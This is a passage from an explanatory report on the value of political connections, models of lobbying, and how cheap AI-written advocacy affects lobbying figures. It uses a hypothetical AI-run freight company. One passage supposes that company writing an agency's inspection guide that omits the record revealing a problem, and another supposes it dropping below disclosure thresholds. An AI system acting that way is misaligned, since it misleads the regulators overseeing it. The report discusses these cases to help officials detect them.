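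Similarly, *Political Connections and Government Contracting* (2024) finds that winning a government contract raises a politically connected company's value in less developed countries but lowers it in more developed ones.

### Connections in the United States

Most American studies find small effects. In spring 2001 Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party, which unexpectedly gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Seema Jayachandran (2006) studied companies that had given "soft money", the unlimited party donations that Congress banned in 2002. According to Milyo, those that had given to the Republicans lost about 0.8% of their market value.

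The loss shows that these companies cared which party ran the Senate, but their donations may have bought nothing, because companies tend to give to the party whose policies already suit them. Attributing the whole effect to the donations would imply a return of more than 700%. Another study in Milyo's review found that large donors' shares did no worse than other companies' when Congress and the courts ended soft money.

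In 2010, the Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling let companies spend freely on elections. In *Citizens United vs. FEC and Corporate Political Activism*, Albuquerque, Lei and colleagues (2015) found that politically connected companies had lower returns at the ruling than others, although the shares of politically active companies should have risen if political money buys favours. One possible reason is that the ruling gave unconnected rivals a new way to compete for influence.

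A company's location seems to matter more than its donations. When Senator Henry Jackson of Washington state died suddenly in 1983, shares of companies based there fell by about 2%. Shares of companies in Georgia, the home state of the Democrat next in line on the Armed Services Committee, rose by about 1%. Companies linked to either senator only by donations showed no abnormal return. Milyo and a colleague found the same pattern when the incoming Speaker of the House resigned in 1998. Companies in the replacement's home state gained 4% relative to those in the departing politician's state, and how much they spent on lobbying made no difference.

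The largest American effect comes from the 2008 financial crisis. On November 21, news leaked that President-elect Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury secretary. Acemoglu and colleagues studied 603 listed financial companies. They counted a company as connected if its executives had met Geithner in the previous two years or served with him on the boards of other organizations, or if it was based in New York City. Connected companies had an abnormal return of about 6% after the first full day of trading and 12% after ten days. Their shares fell in January 2009, when Geithner's tax problems threatened the nomination.

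The government also rescued the bank Citigroup that weekend, so Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the companies whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. Over the whole period, companies that had met Geithner rose 55%, compared with 18% for companies that had not. Much of this gap arose because the market was rallying and the connected companies usually moved more with it. Subtracting the returns predicted from the market's movement cut the gap from 37 percentage points to about 16.

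Even the smaller gap is based on only 15 connected companies. It would also be an overestimate if the crisis had made their shares more sensitive to the market than they were when the researchers estimated β. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues compare connected companies with unconnected ones of similar size, profitability, debt and past share-price behavior, and the effect remains. They think investors expected Geithner, as a Treasury secretary with unusual emergency powers, to listen to and hire people he already knew, and they do not suspect bribery.

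The paper found nothing similar for the other four Treasury secretaries it examined. Goldman Sachs's shares fell by more than the market when its chief executive, Henry Paulson, was nominated in 2006.

Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012) found no benefit from ties to Vice President Dick Cheney either. They identified companies that shared board members with the oil-services company Halliburton while Cheney ran it, and tracked their share prices through his selection as a candidate, the 2000 election and news about his health. They estimated the value of a tie at zero with a small margin of error, so noisy data do not explain the result. Fisman and colleagues credit American institutions with preventing favouritism. Milyo suggests that a vice president may have had less to offer than a Treasury secretary in a crisis.

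### Scandal and reform in the lobbying industry

To value lobbying separately from personal ties, researchers need news that makes all lobbyists less effective. *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying* (Borisov, Goldman and Gupta, 2014) uses January 3, 2006, the day the prominent lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing officials. His plea gave politicians a reason to avoid lobbyists, so companies that depended on lobbying should have lost value.

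Borisov and colleagues followed 617 large companies, 421 of which had lobbied in the previous three years. Over three days, a company that had spent $100,000 more on lobbying lost about $1.2 million more in value, or $12 per dollar. They regard this as a lower limit on the value of lobbying, because the scandal made lobbying harder but did not end it. The ratio compares three years of spending with all the future profits that investors no longer expected, so it is not a yearly return.

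Some of the lost value may have come from improper lobbying. The losses associated with lobbying were larger at companies that had faced action from the Securities and Exchange Commission and at companies without a strong ethics code. Companies that had employed Abramoff's associates also lost more. In November 2008, the FBI secretly raided another lobbying firm, the PMA Group. The stock prices of companies that lobbied showed no distinct reaction at the time, but companies that lobbied more lost value when the media reported the raid in February 2009.

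Milyo offers another explanation of the Abramoff result. The scandal brought bad publicity to every company with lobbyists, and investors may have reacted to that publicity rather than to any loss of influence.

Congress responded to the scandal with the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007, which restricted gifts from lobbyists and introduced the quarterly lobbying reports described earlier. Blau, Stewart and Whitby (2018), in *How Does Lobbying Regulation Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*, studied 482 listed companies that had lobbied. The companies' shares had abnormal returns of −0.7% over three days and −1.4% over 21 days around the day the president signed the act.

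These losses are weak evidence that lobbying was valuable. After Blau and colleagues controlled for differences such as size and share price, companies that lobbied did no worse than companies that did not. Each additional 1% of assets spent on lobbying was still associated with a further loss of 1.94% over 11 days. But the average company spent only 0.14% of its assets on lobbying, which implies a loss of about 0.27%.

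The signing was also unlikely to surprise investors, because both chambers had already passed the bill. Blau and colleagues found no significant reaction when Congress introduced it or when either chamber passed it. Most of the fall came in the days just before the signing, and they interpret this as investors anticipating the law. Other news in those days could also have contributed.

### Lower values among companies that lobby

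In several long-run comparisons, companies that lobby are worth less than similar companies that do not, the opposite of what we would expect if lobbying made companies more valuable. Hadani and Schuler (2013) studied 1,114 large and medium-sized American companies from 1998 to 2008. According to a summary in *Is Lobbying Valuable*, they found that lobbying, donations and having former officials on the board were all associated with lower market value.

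*Is Lobbying Valuable* measures value with Tobin's q, which divides a company's market value by the cost of replacing its assets. A q above 1 suggests that investors value something besides those assets, such as a brand or, possibly, political influence. Companies averaged a q of 1.85 in years when they lobbied and 2.85 in years when they did not. When the study compares each company with itself in other years and controls for size, debt and other traits, lobbying is associated with a q only about 0.11 lower.

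The same study uses another method to deal with selection bias and finds that lobbying lowers q by 1.15 to 1.28, more than ten times the earlier estimate. This method uses companies that start or stop lobbying to estimate the value of each choice. The data don't show what companies that never lobby would be worth if they did, so the researcher has to assume a highest and a lowest value for them.

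Those companies make up about three-quarters of the data, so the assumption strongly affects the result. The result implies that if every company lobbied, the average q would be only 0.61 to 0.75. Under the study's formula, that requires assumed values below about 1 for companies that never lobbied, far below the 1.85 of companies that did. The smaller estimate of 0.11 is more believable.

Other comparisons find no penalty. *Do Campaign Contributions and Lobbying Expenditures by Firms Create "Political" Capital?* (Hersch, Netter and Pope, 2008) found little relationship between lobbying and Tobin's q among large companies. It concludes that investors treat lobbying as a running cost, whereas they treat research and advertising as ways of building a lasting asset. One study in Blau and colleagues' review found that shares of the companies that lobbied most beat the market.

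### How lobbying can help companies that are worth less

An event study measures what investors lose or gain when a political connection changes, but not what the company paid for the connection. Suppose a company has spent $60 million building political ties that are now worth $50 million to it. If a scandal destroys the ties, the company's value will fall by $50 million, and an event study will correctly find that the ties were valuable. A long-run comparison also reflects the spending, so it may correctly find that the company is worth $10 million less than a similar one that never lobbied.

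Managers may pay too much for influence because they benefit from it personally. Skaife, Veenman and Werner (2013), as described by Blau and colleagues, found that chief executives of companies that lobby earn significantly more than other chief executives, and that their companies have lower valuations. Another study in the same review found that companies that donate more to candidates tend to have weaker corporate governance. Lobbying might then be a symptom of managers spending shareholders' money carelessly, and that carelessness would lower the company's value even if the lobbying itself did no harm.

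The problems that lead some companies to lobby also lower their value. Hersch and colleagues cite Microsoft during its antitrust case and companies facing asbestos lawsuits. Suppose a lawsuit lowers a company's value by $100 million, and it spends $1 million on lobbyists who win a change in the law worth $20 million to the company. The lobbying returned 20 times what it cost, but the company is still worth $81 million less than before the lawsuit.

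Political ties can also raise sales without raising profits. Faccio (2010), in *Differences between Politically Connected and Nonconnected Firms*, found that connected companies had larger market shares than others but performed worse on accounting measures.

### What a connection is ordinarily worth

| News | Companies affected | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours about Suharto's health, 1995–1997 | Most dependent Indonesian companies, compared with least dependent | Up to 3.8 points lower; about 23 if Suharto had died |
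| Senator Jackson's death, 1983 | Companies in Jackson's home state | About 2% lower |
| Senator Jeffords's switch, 2001 | Donors to the Republican Party | About 0.8% lower |
| Events in Dick Cheney's career, from 2000 | Companies with ties to Cheney | None |
| Geithner's nomination, 2008 | Connected financial companies | About 12% higher after ten days |
| Abramoff's guilty plea, 2006 | Companies that lobbied more | About $12 lower per extra dollar of lobbying |
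| Lobbying reform, 2007 | Companies that lobbied | 0.7% to 1.4% lower, but no different from other companies after controls |

In normal times, a connection with one politician seems to be worth between nothing and about 2% of an American company's value. Elections can matter more. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of congressional elections that found a gap of 1.7% to 6.8% between companies connected to winners and those connected to losers. A benefit above 10% would be unusual in the United States outside a crisis, but it might be ordinary where courts are weak and one leader controls licences and loans.

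How much discretion an official has may matter as much as which country the official serves in. Geithner and Cheney served in the United States within a few years of each other, but investors put a high value only on ties to Geithner, who was about to decide which banks would get public money. A freight company's tie to its licensing agency would likewise be worth more if one official could refuse a licence without explanation than if the official had to follow published rules.

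These studies mostly measure ties that an AI-run company would lack, such as old friendships with government officials or service with them on charity boards. It might have to rely more on hired lobbyists who have those ties. This is another reason, besides its small workforce, that it might need a larger lobbying budget for the same influence.

### Companies without a share price

An event study needs a share price, so it can't be used if an AI-run freight company is privately owned. Blau and colleagues began with about 750 companies that had lobbied but lost nearly 200 when they looked for share prices, probably because many were unlisted. Fisman points out that even a listed company's recorded price won't reflect a loss in value if nobody trades the share on the day of the news. Acemoglu and colleagues also used the price of insurance against a company's default, but they had this for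 only 30 of their 603 companies.

Even when a company has a share price, the method can rarely show what that company's political connection is worth. Suppose the company's daily abnormal returns typically vary by 2 percentage points for reasons unrelated to politics. Over three days, the typical variation is 2 × √3, or about 3.5 points, so nobody could distinguish a 1% political effect from chance. The method can show what connections are usually worth across many companies. Averaging 400 companies would cut the variation to 3.5 ÷ √400, or about 0.17 points, if their unexplained movements were independent.

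The freight official could still learn from listed competitors. If their shares fell 2% when the agency unexpectedly proposed a rule, the official could roughly estimate what the rule would cost a similar unlisted company, and so how much that company might reasonably spend to oppose it.

Share prices are less useful for detecting influence that has no commercial purpose. If an AI-run company persuaded an agency to end software inspections that cost the company $10,000 a year, its share price would hardly move. Investors might even sell if they thought the inspections protected them.

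## Whether lobbying money buys influence or supplies information

Investors can put a price on a political connection without knowing what it does. The AI-run freight company might use its $400,000 to trade favours with officials, to give them facts they lack, or to do work their staff have no time for. Its lobbying report would look the same in each case. Researchers have modelled all three kinds of lobbying, and the models differ on when a company should lobby, whom it should approach and whom it should hire.

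### Policy in exchange for support

In Grossman and Helpman's (1994) *Protection for Sale*, interest groups bid for tariffs with campaign contributions, and the government cares about both the money and the welfare of voters. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in a paper with the same main title, write the government's objective as

G = βW + (1 − β)C

W is the welfare of the whole population in dollars, C is total contributions, and β is the weight on welfare, between 0 and 1. A government with β = 1 ignores contributions, while one with β = 0.5 values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of welfare. The government accepts a policy that costs the country $1 only if it brings in at least β ÷ (1 − β) dollars of contributions.

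Goldberg and Maggi estimated β at about 0.98 from American barriers to manufactured imports in 1983. At that weight, the government would want at least 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = $49 in contributions for each dollar of harm to the country. Their 1997 draft put that ratio between 50 and 88.

The government in this model resists waste much more than it resists moving money from the public to a company, because W adds everyone's welfare together, including the company's. Suppose a rule change would earn a freight company $3 million and cost everyone else $3.1 million. The country would lose a net $100,000, so the government would want $4.9 million, which is more than the change is worth to the company. If everyone else lost only $3.02 million, the net loss would be $20,000 and the price would be at least $980,000, well below the company's $3 million gain.

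Politicians need not be greedy to behave this way. Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, show that parties competing for seats using campaign money act as if they maximize a weighted sum of this kind.

The evidence that governments make such trades is thin. Goldberg and Maggi found import barriers broadly consistent with the model, but one of its main predictions, about industries with a lobby, had only weak statistical support. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) simulated a simpler world in which organized industries get quotas whenever imports surge. The usual test still gave estimates that fit the model, so passing it does not show that industries bought their protection.

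Trading money for votes is also hard to enforce, because neither side can sue if the other breaks the deal. In a repeated version of Grossman and Helpman's model, Yang concludes that groups should pay as little as possible before the government carries out the policy. Stratmann's study of farm bills found that farm groups gave money shortly before and after key votes, but the estimated price of a vote was only $180 in extra contributions in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Hall and Deardorff (2006) remark in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that legislators selling at that price were practically giving their votes away.

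These models describe campaign contributions. Lobbying money does not go to the official, so lobbying can buy influence only if the official benefits in some other way, such as a future job or the lobbyist's own donations.

### Paying to be believed

A company usually knows more than an official about how a rule will affect it, but it has a reason to exaggerate. In a signalling model, the company makes its claim more believable by spending money that it would be less willing to spend if the claim were false. Potters and van Winden published a model of this kind in 1992 and tested it in *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (2000).

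The same game applies to freight companies. Suppose a new brake rule would badly hurt one company in three and mildly inconvenience the rest. Each company knows which group it belongs to, but the official does not. The official will exempt a company only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that the rule would hurt it badly. An exemption is worth $600,000 to a badly hurt company and $200,000 to a mildly affected one, and lobbying for it costs $50,000.

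If the official exempted every company that lobbied, they would all lobby, and lobbying would reveal nothing. In the most plausible equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course, every badly hurt company lobbies and so does a quarter of the mildly affected ones. Out of twelve companies, that makes four badly hurt and two mildly affected. A company that lobbies therefore has exactly a two-thirds chance of being badly hurt, and the official grants a quarter of the requests. A mildly affected company expects to gain

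1/4 × $200,000 = $50,000

which just covers the cost, so it has no reason to lobby more often or less often.

Now suppose lobbying costs $150,000. The same companies lobby, but the official grants three-quarters of the requests, because 3/4 × $200,000 = $150,000. Spending per company and the success rate have both tripled, although no official has received anything. An observer who saw these increases could easily conclude that the companies had bought influence.

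The official does no better with this information than by refusing every request, because the odds after lobbying are exactly at the official's threshold. Both sides would gain if mildly affected companies never bluffed.

Potters and van Winden ran the game with 142 students and 30 professionals, many of them public affairs officers. The players bet on the colour of a hidden disk, with the same odds as in the freight example.

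| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a costly message when the claim is true | 100% | 73% |
| Sends a costly message when the claim is false | 25% | 46% |
| Official agrees after a cheap message | 25% | 27% |
| Official agrees after an expensive message | 75% | 52% |
| Official agrees after no message | 0% | 7% |

Players in the official's role gave more weight to expensive messages, as the model predicts, but those in the lobbyist's role bluffed almost twice as often as predicted. Bluffing fell from 54% to 37% when messages became more expensive, whereas the model predicts no change. The professionals spoke up more often than the students when the truth favored them (87% against 70%) but bluffed just as often. One in five professionals always reported honestly, compared with one in 25 students. Under professional codes, lobbyists must never mislead, and most of the professionals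 broke that rule when money was at stake in a laboratory game, although lobbyists at work also have reputations to lose.

Officials can also check what lobbyists tell them. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) models lobbying that can prompt an official to investigate, which makes a false claim a poor investment. But the signalling account depends on lobbying being expensive, and cheap AI-written messages make that less true.

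### Free staff work for allies

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Neither vote buying nor persuasion easily explains this, since a group should not need to pay for a vote it already has or persuade an ally. Some theorists argue that groups lobby wavering allies to stop opponents from winning them over, but Hall and Deardorff object that groups lobby their strongest allies too.

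In the subsidy model of lobbying, lobbyists help legislators act on views they already hold, rather than trying to change those views. Legislators care about many subjects and have few staff, while a lobbyist specializes in one or two subjects. Lobbyists supply research, draft speeches and amendments, and political intelligence such as a count of likely votes.

Suppose a legislator's office has 40 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on trucking. A lobbyist writes a trucking speech that saves the office eight hours. If the legislator divides the saved time in the same proportions as before, only two of those hours go to trucking and six go to subjects the lobbyist's client does not care about.

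Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the lobbyist's help grows with the office's own effort. If a lobbyist contributes an hour of research for every hour the staff spend on trucking, each staff hour produces twice as much, so the legislator might raise the staff's time on trucking from 10 hours to 15. The office then gets 30 hours' worth of trucking work, and other subjects get five fewer hours of staff time.

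Lobbying that helps allied legislators do their work could have a large effect without changing any votes, because it could change which bills, amendments and negotiations they take on. Such help also explains why legislators meet with think tanks and consumer groups that have no campaign money to give, which is hard to explain if legislators sell access. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll, 2018) adds that policymakers sometimes prompt this help deliberately. For example, a regulator short of engineers might leave a company to do the safety analysis for its own proposal.

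Research on whom lobbyists approach fits this model fairly well. De Figueiredo and Richter see growing agreement that groups lobby both their allies and legislators near the middle, but not firm opponents. They note that most of this research relies on surveys or inference, because American lobbying reports do not name the legislators contacted.

A stricter law requires lobbyists for foreign interests to name the politicians they contact. Hirsch and colleagues used those records to follow 219 lobbyists, according to Bombardini and Trebbi's review. Lobbyists were more likely to contact politicians who shared their ideology, but they brought fewer clients to the politicians closest to them. One explanation is that lobbyists protect a valuable relationship by bringing only the strongest cases, in which case a personal connection would make the information more reliable.

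### Whom lobbyists know and what they know

Many lobbyists used to work for the politicians they now lobby. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines how the revenue of former Senate staff changes when their old boss leaves office. The lobbyist loses a connection but keeps their knowledge of policy, so a fall in revenue indicates what clients were paying for the connection.

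When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24% of their revenue. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for more senior senators. An earlier column by the same researchers, *"Revolving door" lobbyists* (2010), puts the loss at 20%, or $177,000 a year. The working paper also found a sharp drop after a small number of unexpected departures, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). This matters because senators might choose to retire when their party's prospects are fading, which would hurt their former staff anyway.

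The result shows that clients pay for connections, but this is not quite the same as paying for favours. A former aide is partly selling knowledge of one senator, such as what the senator worries about, which arguments work, and who in the office reads the memos. That knowledge, like the ability to obtain favours, loses its value when the senator leaves. About three-quarters of the revenue remained after the senator left, so clients were also buying something besides the connection.

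Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, looked at what lobbyists do when a politician changes committees. If lobbyists sell expertise, a health care specialist should keep working on health care and lobby the politician's successor. If they sell access, the specialist should follow the politician to the new subject, such as defence. The study covered lobbying from 1999 to 2008, when about 37,000 people worked as lobbyists.

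Lobbyists tended to take up new subjects when politicians they knew changed committees, and former members of Congress were especially likely to. Specialists earned no larger premium when their subject became more important in Congress, although demand for expertise should have risen. When a politician joined a committee, lobbyists already active there tried to get to know the newcomer, partly through campaign donations.

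Bombardini and Trebbi conclude from this study, which they co-wrote, that access matters more than expertise in the market for lobbyists. But they also found that expertise has market value. Specialists' contacts were more evenly split between the parties than those of other lobbyists, which suggests politicians will listen to an expert from the other side.

The balance may differ outside the United States. An unpublished Canadian study by Hickey, cited in the same review, found that only about 6% of lobbyists followed ministers who moved to new posts. Individual ministers may be less useful contacts in a parliamentary system, where parties have more control. A lobbyist who changes subject to follow an official might therefore be unusual in Ottawa but not in Washington.

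### Money, access and outcomes

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, although the richer side should usually win if money buys policy directly. They chose 98 issues before Congress at random and interviewed lobbyists and officials on the different sides. De Figueiredo and Richter report that businesses, trade and professional associations, and coalitions formed around an issue made up 54% of the groups involved.

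This counts against the idea that whoever spends the most wins, but money could still have influence. Wealthy groups may have won the policies they wanted years ago and now spend heavily just to keep them. Random sampling also represents typical issues fairly but catches few of the small, private requests that never become an issue in Congress.

Wolton argues that politicians may give way to a group that can threaten an expensive public campaign before the group spends much on direct lobbying. A group can therefore have strong influence even when the measured effect of its lobbying spending is small. *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) shows that the money flowing to one policymaker also depends on the views and powers of all the others, so spending alone is weak evidence of whether a group is lobbying friends or trying to win over sceptics.

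Money seems to help people get meetings with policymakers. In a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns. The group randomly chose which offices to tell about the donations. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew it would be meeting donors.

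Random assignment rules out selection bias, but the experiment did not measure any later effect on policy, and a single group arranged all the meetings. The result fits a mixture of the exchange and information accounts, in which money buys a meeting and the visitors still have to make their case.

Regulators' decisions are better documented than legislators', because American agencies have to publish most proposed rules and take public comments. Yackee and Yackee (2006), whom Bombardini and Trebbi cite, studied comments on 40 rules at four agencies and found that the agencies were more likely to make changes that businesses requested than changes that others requested. Either account could explain this, since businesses may have more to offer officials or may know more about what a rule will cost.

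### Charities as a route to influence

Companies can also give something of value to a politician's constituents. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, by Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Trebbi (2020), examines grants from charitable foundations linked to large American corporations. When a representative joins a committee that matters to a company, the company's foundation gives more to charities in their district. A district's needs are unlikely to change when its representative joins a committee, so the timing suggests a political motive.

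Estimates of the amount vary, and none of it appears in lobbying reports. Bombardini and Trebbi's 2019 review gives about $2.9 billion a year, close to everything that organizations then reported spending on federal lobbying. The version published in 2020 puts it at about 35% of federal lobbying, or just over $1 billion. Even the lower figure exceeds the $200 million to $250 million a year that political action committees gave to candidates.

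*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) used software to compare the wording of comments sent to federal agencies by companies and charities, and found that a charity's comments became more like a company's soon after the company donated to it. When both commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule also became more like the company's comment. An official who receives the same argument from a trucking company and a road-safety charity will probably give it more weight, because the charity seems to have no stake in the decision.

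The donation may not have changed anyone's mind, because companies could be choosing charities that already agree with them and helping them afford to comment, much as lobbyists help friendly legislators. Even then, the official would overestimate how many independent sources support the claim. Lyon and Maxwell, in *Astroturf*, analyse this kind of strategy, in which a company shapes what other groups tell a decision-maker, and find that it leaves the decision-maker worse off.

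Companies can also pay politicians through ordinary business. When Silvio Berlusconi was Italy's prime minister, companies in heavily regulated industries moved hundreds of millions of euros of advertising to his television channels, according to a study by DellaVigna and colleagues that Bombardini and Trebbi describe. This looks much more like buying influence than supplying information, although the advertising purchases were legal.

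### Signs an observer could look for

| | Exchange | Signalling | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rewards come mostly after a favourable decision | Spending comes before the decision, while the official is unsure | Help continues for as long as officials are working on the subject |
| Targets | Officials who can deliver the decision | Officials who might change their minds | Allies, especially powerful ones |
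| Hires | Friends and former colleagues of the official | People whom officials trust to tell the truth | Specialists who can draft and analyse |
| Content | Few reasons, because the reward matters more | Claims that would be expensive or risky to make falsely | Finished work, such as draft rules and cost estimates |

A company can do all of this at once, and one lobbyist may fit several columns, so the table works better for comparing a company with its competitors than for classifying a single meeting. If 12 of 20 human-run freight companies employ someone who used to work at the licensing agency, the official learns very little from the AI-run company hiring one too.

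The agency has an advantage over most researchers because it can find out which of its staff the company contacted. It can then check whom the company contacts after a manager changes jobs within the agency. Suppose the manager who licenses trucks moves to the office that regulates warehouses. If the company sends its brake data to the new licensing manager, it probably cares about the subject. If its lobbyist follows the old manager and starts lobbying on warehouses, the relationship probably matters more. Even then, the manager may just trust a lobbyist who has always been accurate.

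The content of lobbying is often easier to judge. If a company supplies brake test results that include the failures, any competent official can use them, so the company does not need a friendly one. The official can also ask a colleague who has never met the lobbyist whether the file is persuasive. A request made to only one person, without reasons, is more suspicious. A private meeting alone is not suspicious, because the company may have trade secrets to protect, and public comments can also be one-sided.

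The most direct sign that a company is buying influence is a personal benefit to the official making the decision. If the company offers the licensing manager a job while her decision is pending, or its foundation makes a first grant to her husband's charity a month after she rules in the company's favour, the agency has a reason to investigate even if the company spent little on lobbying. A job offer two years after the decision would be much harder to interpret, because regulated companies also hire former officials for their knowledge of the rules.

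A subsidy can leave an agency dependent on a company even if the company pays no bribe and makes no false claim. Suppose the licensing agency has one software engineer, and the AI-run company offers to write the agency's guide to inspecting software like its own. The guide could be accurate and save months of work but leave out the one record that would reveal a problem, and the agency might have nobody able to notice. The agency could accept the help and still pay an outside engineer to check the guide, or ask a competitor what is missing from it.

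## What cheap AI-written advocacy does to spending figures

If the AI-run company did write the inspection guide, the work might barely show in its lobbying report. Nearly all the evidence on ordinary lobbying comes from work done by skilled people, so more lobbying meant more hours and higher spending. At $200 an hour, a $400,000 budget pays for 2,000 hours of research, drafting and meetings. Software that drafts a cost estimate in minutes weakens the link between the amount of lobbying and the amount spent. The AI-run company could spend $400,000 and produce far more than a human-run competitor with the same budget, or it could match the competitor's output and report very little spending. Which happens depends on how its rivals and the officials react.

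### A contest between two rivals

Suppose two equal freight companies want the same licence, which is worth V dollars to the winner. Each sends the agency briefs that cost c dollars apiece, and its chance of winning is its share of all the briefs. A company that sends x briefs while its rival sends y can expect to gain

V × x ÷ (x + y) − c × x

One more brief adds about V × y ÷ (x + y)² to a company's expected winnings, so the company keeps writing until that amount falls to c, the cost of a brief. Because the companies are equal, x = y, and the condition becomes V ÷ (4x) = c. Each company therefore sends V ÷ (4c) briefs and spends V ÷ 4. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

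If the licence is worth $1.6 million and a brief costs $10,000, each company sends 40 briefs and spends $400,000. If AI cuts the cost of a brief to $1,000, each sends 400 and still spends $400,000. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, and would lower that chance by cutting back alone. An official who tracked only their spending would miss the tenfold increase in briefs.

This result assumes that both companies get the cheaper technology, that they compete for one fixed prize, and that officials give every brief the same weight no matter how many arrive. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions fail.

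| Situation | Briefs | Spending per company |
|---|---|---|
| A brief costs $10,000 | 40 each | $400,000 |
| The cost falls to $1,000 for both | 400 each | $400,000 |
| The cost falls to $1,000 for the AI-run company only | 132 and 13 | $132,000 |
| It falls for both, but officials accept at most 80 briefs from each | 80 each | $80,000 |
| It falls for both, but officials give an AI-written brief a tenth of the weight | 400 each | $400,000 |
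| It falls, the company has no rival, and 40 briefs are enough | 40 | $40,000 |

The third row is the most awkward for an overseer, because both companies would report the same fall in spending, of about two-thirds, while the AI-run company's chance of winning rises to 91%. When costs differ, each company spends the same amount, V × c₁c₂ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)², but here the AI-run company sends ten times as many briefs as its rival, which has cut back. In the last row, the company's spending drops to $10,000 a quarter, which is below the US registration threshold, so it might drop off the register without lobbying any less.

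In practice, officials' attention is limited. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) observes that AI produces text very quickly while the capacity of human experts hardly changes. How officials ration their time affects what companies spend. If officials accept only 80 briefs from each company, a company gains nothing by paying for more. If they pick 80 at random from all the briefs submitted, each extra brief raises its sender's expected share of those read, so the companies have a reason to keep sending 400 each even though most go unread.

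Agencies can also use AI to read the comments they receive. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether a comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments into categories, according to Lee (2026) in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes grouping comments by the issues they raise and flagging near-duplicates that a single organization generated. If an agency counted arguments instead of comments, 400 briefs that made the same three arguments would count as three. Companies would then have more reason to pay for new evidence than for more comments.

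Cheap lobbying also makes smaller prizes worth pursuing. In the contest, each company expects to make V ÷ 4 after paying for its briefs. If it must first spend $25,000 learning about an issue, it will compete only for prizes above $100,000. If AI cuts that starting cost to $2,500, any prize above $10,000 becomes worthwhile. If the AI-run company could use its software to campaign against the $10,000-a-year inspections for $4,000 instead of $400,000, the campaign would make commercial sense and no longer look odd.

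### When the threat of lobbying is enough

Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, model an industry that tries to weaken a rule after an agency proposes it. Their model is about lobbying in general, but the cost of lobbying is one of its variables. An amount of effort e costs the industry αe², so a low α means cheap lobbying. The agency dislikes the pressure, and each unit costs it β. If the agency wants a rule of strictness A and Congress has left it enough freedom, their equations give

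final strictness = A − β ÷ (2α)

effort = final strictness ÷ α

Suppose that A is 10 and β is 2, in arbitrary units.

| Cost of lobbying (α) | Final strictness | Effort | Spending (αe²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, cheaper lobbying leads to more of it. But the agency can foresee how hard the industry will fight, and eventually it concedes in advance. In the last row, the industry gets exactly what it wants and spends nothing. Groll and O'Halloran suggest that this outcome could define capture. A fall in spending could therefore mean that a company has lost interest in a rule or that it has already won.

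The prediction holds only if the agency knows how much pressure is coming and finds it hard to resist. An agency that can sort 10,000 comments in an afternoon might not mind receiving them. In the model, this corresponds to a low β, which keeps the rule strict.

### Experiments with AI-written letters and comments

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a field experiment, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, such as gun control and taxes. Kreps and Kriner used these letters to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3.

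Legislators replied to the AI-written emails almost as often as to the human-written ones, with an overall difference of 2%. The rates were almost the same on gun control and health policy, but the AI-written emails got slightly fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some contained obvious mistakes, such as "Rebecca Johnson" claiming to be a single father.

GPT-3 is very old, so today's models would probably do at least as well. But a reply shows only that someone in the office thought the writer deserved an answer. The experiment did not test whether the emails changed a legislator's mind or vote.

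Current models write comments that differ from people's. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked several models how proposed federal rules should change and compared the answers with real public comments. Only 18% to 30% of the AI feedback matched points that people had made. The models criticized proposals in broader terms, with fewer citations and less technical detail. Most models' answers were closest to the government's own views and furthest from those of labor unions.

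An AI-run company might do better, because its software could draw on the company's accident records and repair bills. The comparison also measured resemblance to human comments, so even a good point would count as a mismatch if nobody else had raised it. Few experiments follow AI-written arguments through to an official's decision, so much of the evidence on influence comes from real campaigns, where many other things were happening at once.

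### Generated comments in practice

Mass commenting predates chatbots. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reconsidered its internet rules in 2017, it received 21.7 million comments, including seven million that one college student submitted with a script. Kreps and Kriner note that only 6% were unique, which made the manipulation easy to spot. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, an earlier report, found no crisis and no evidence of widespread harm to rulemaking. Language models can word every comment differently, which removes the main clue to this kind of manipulation.

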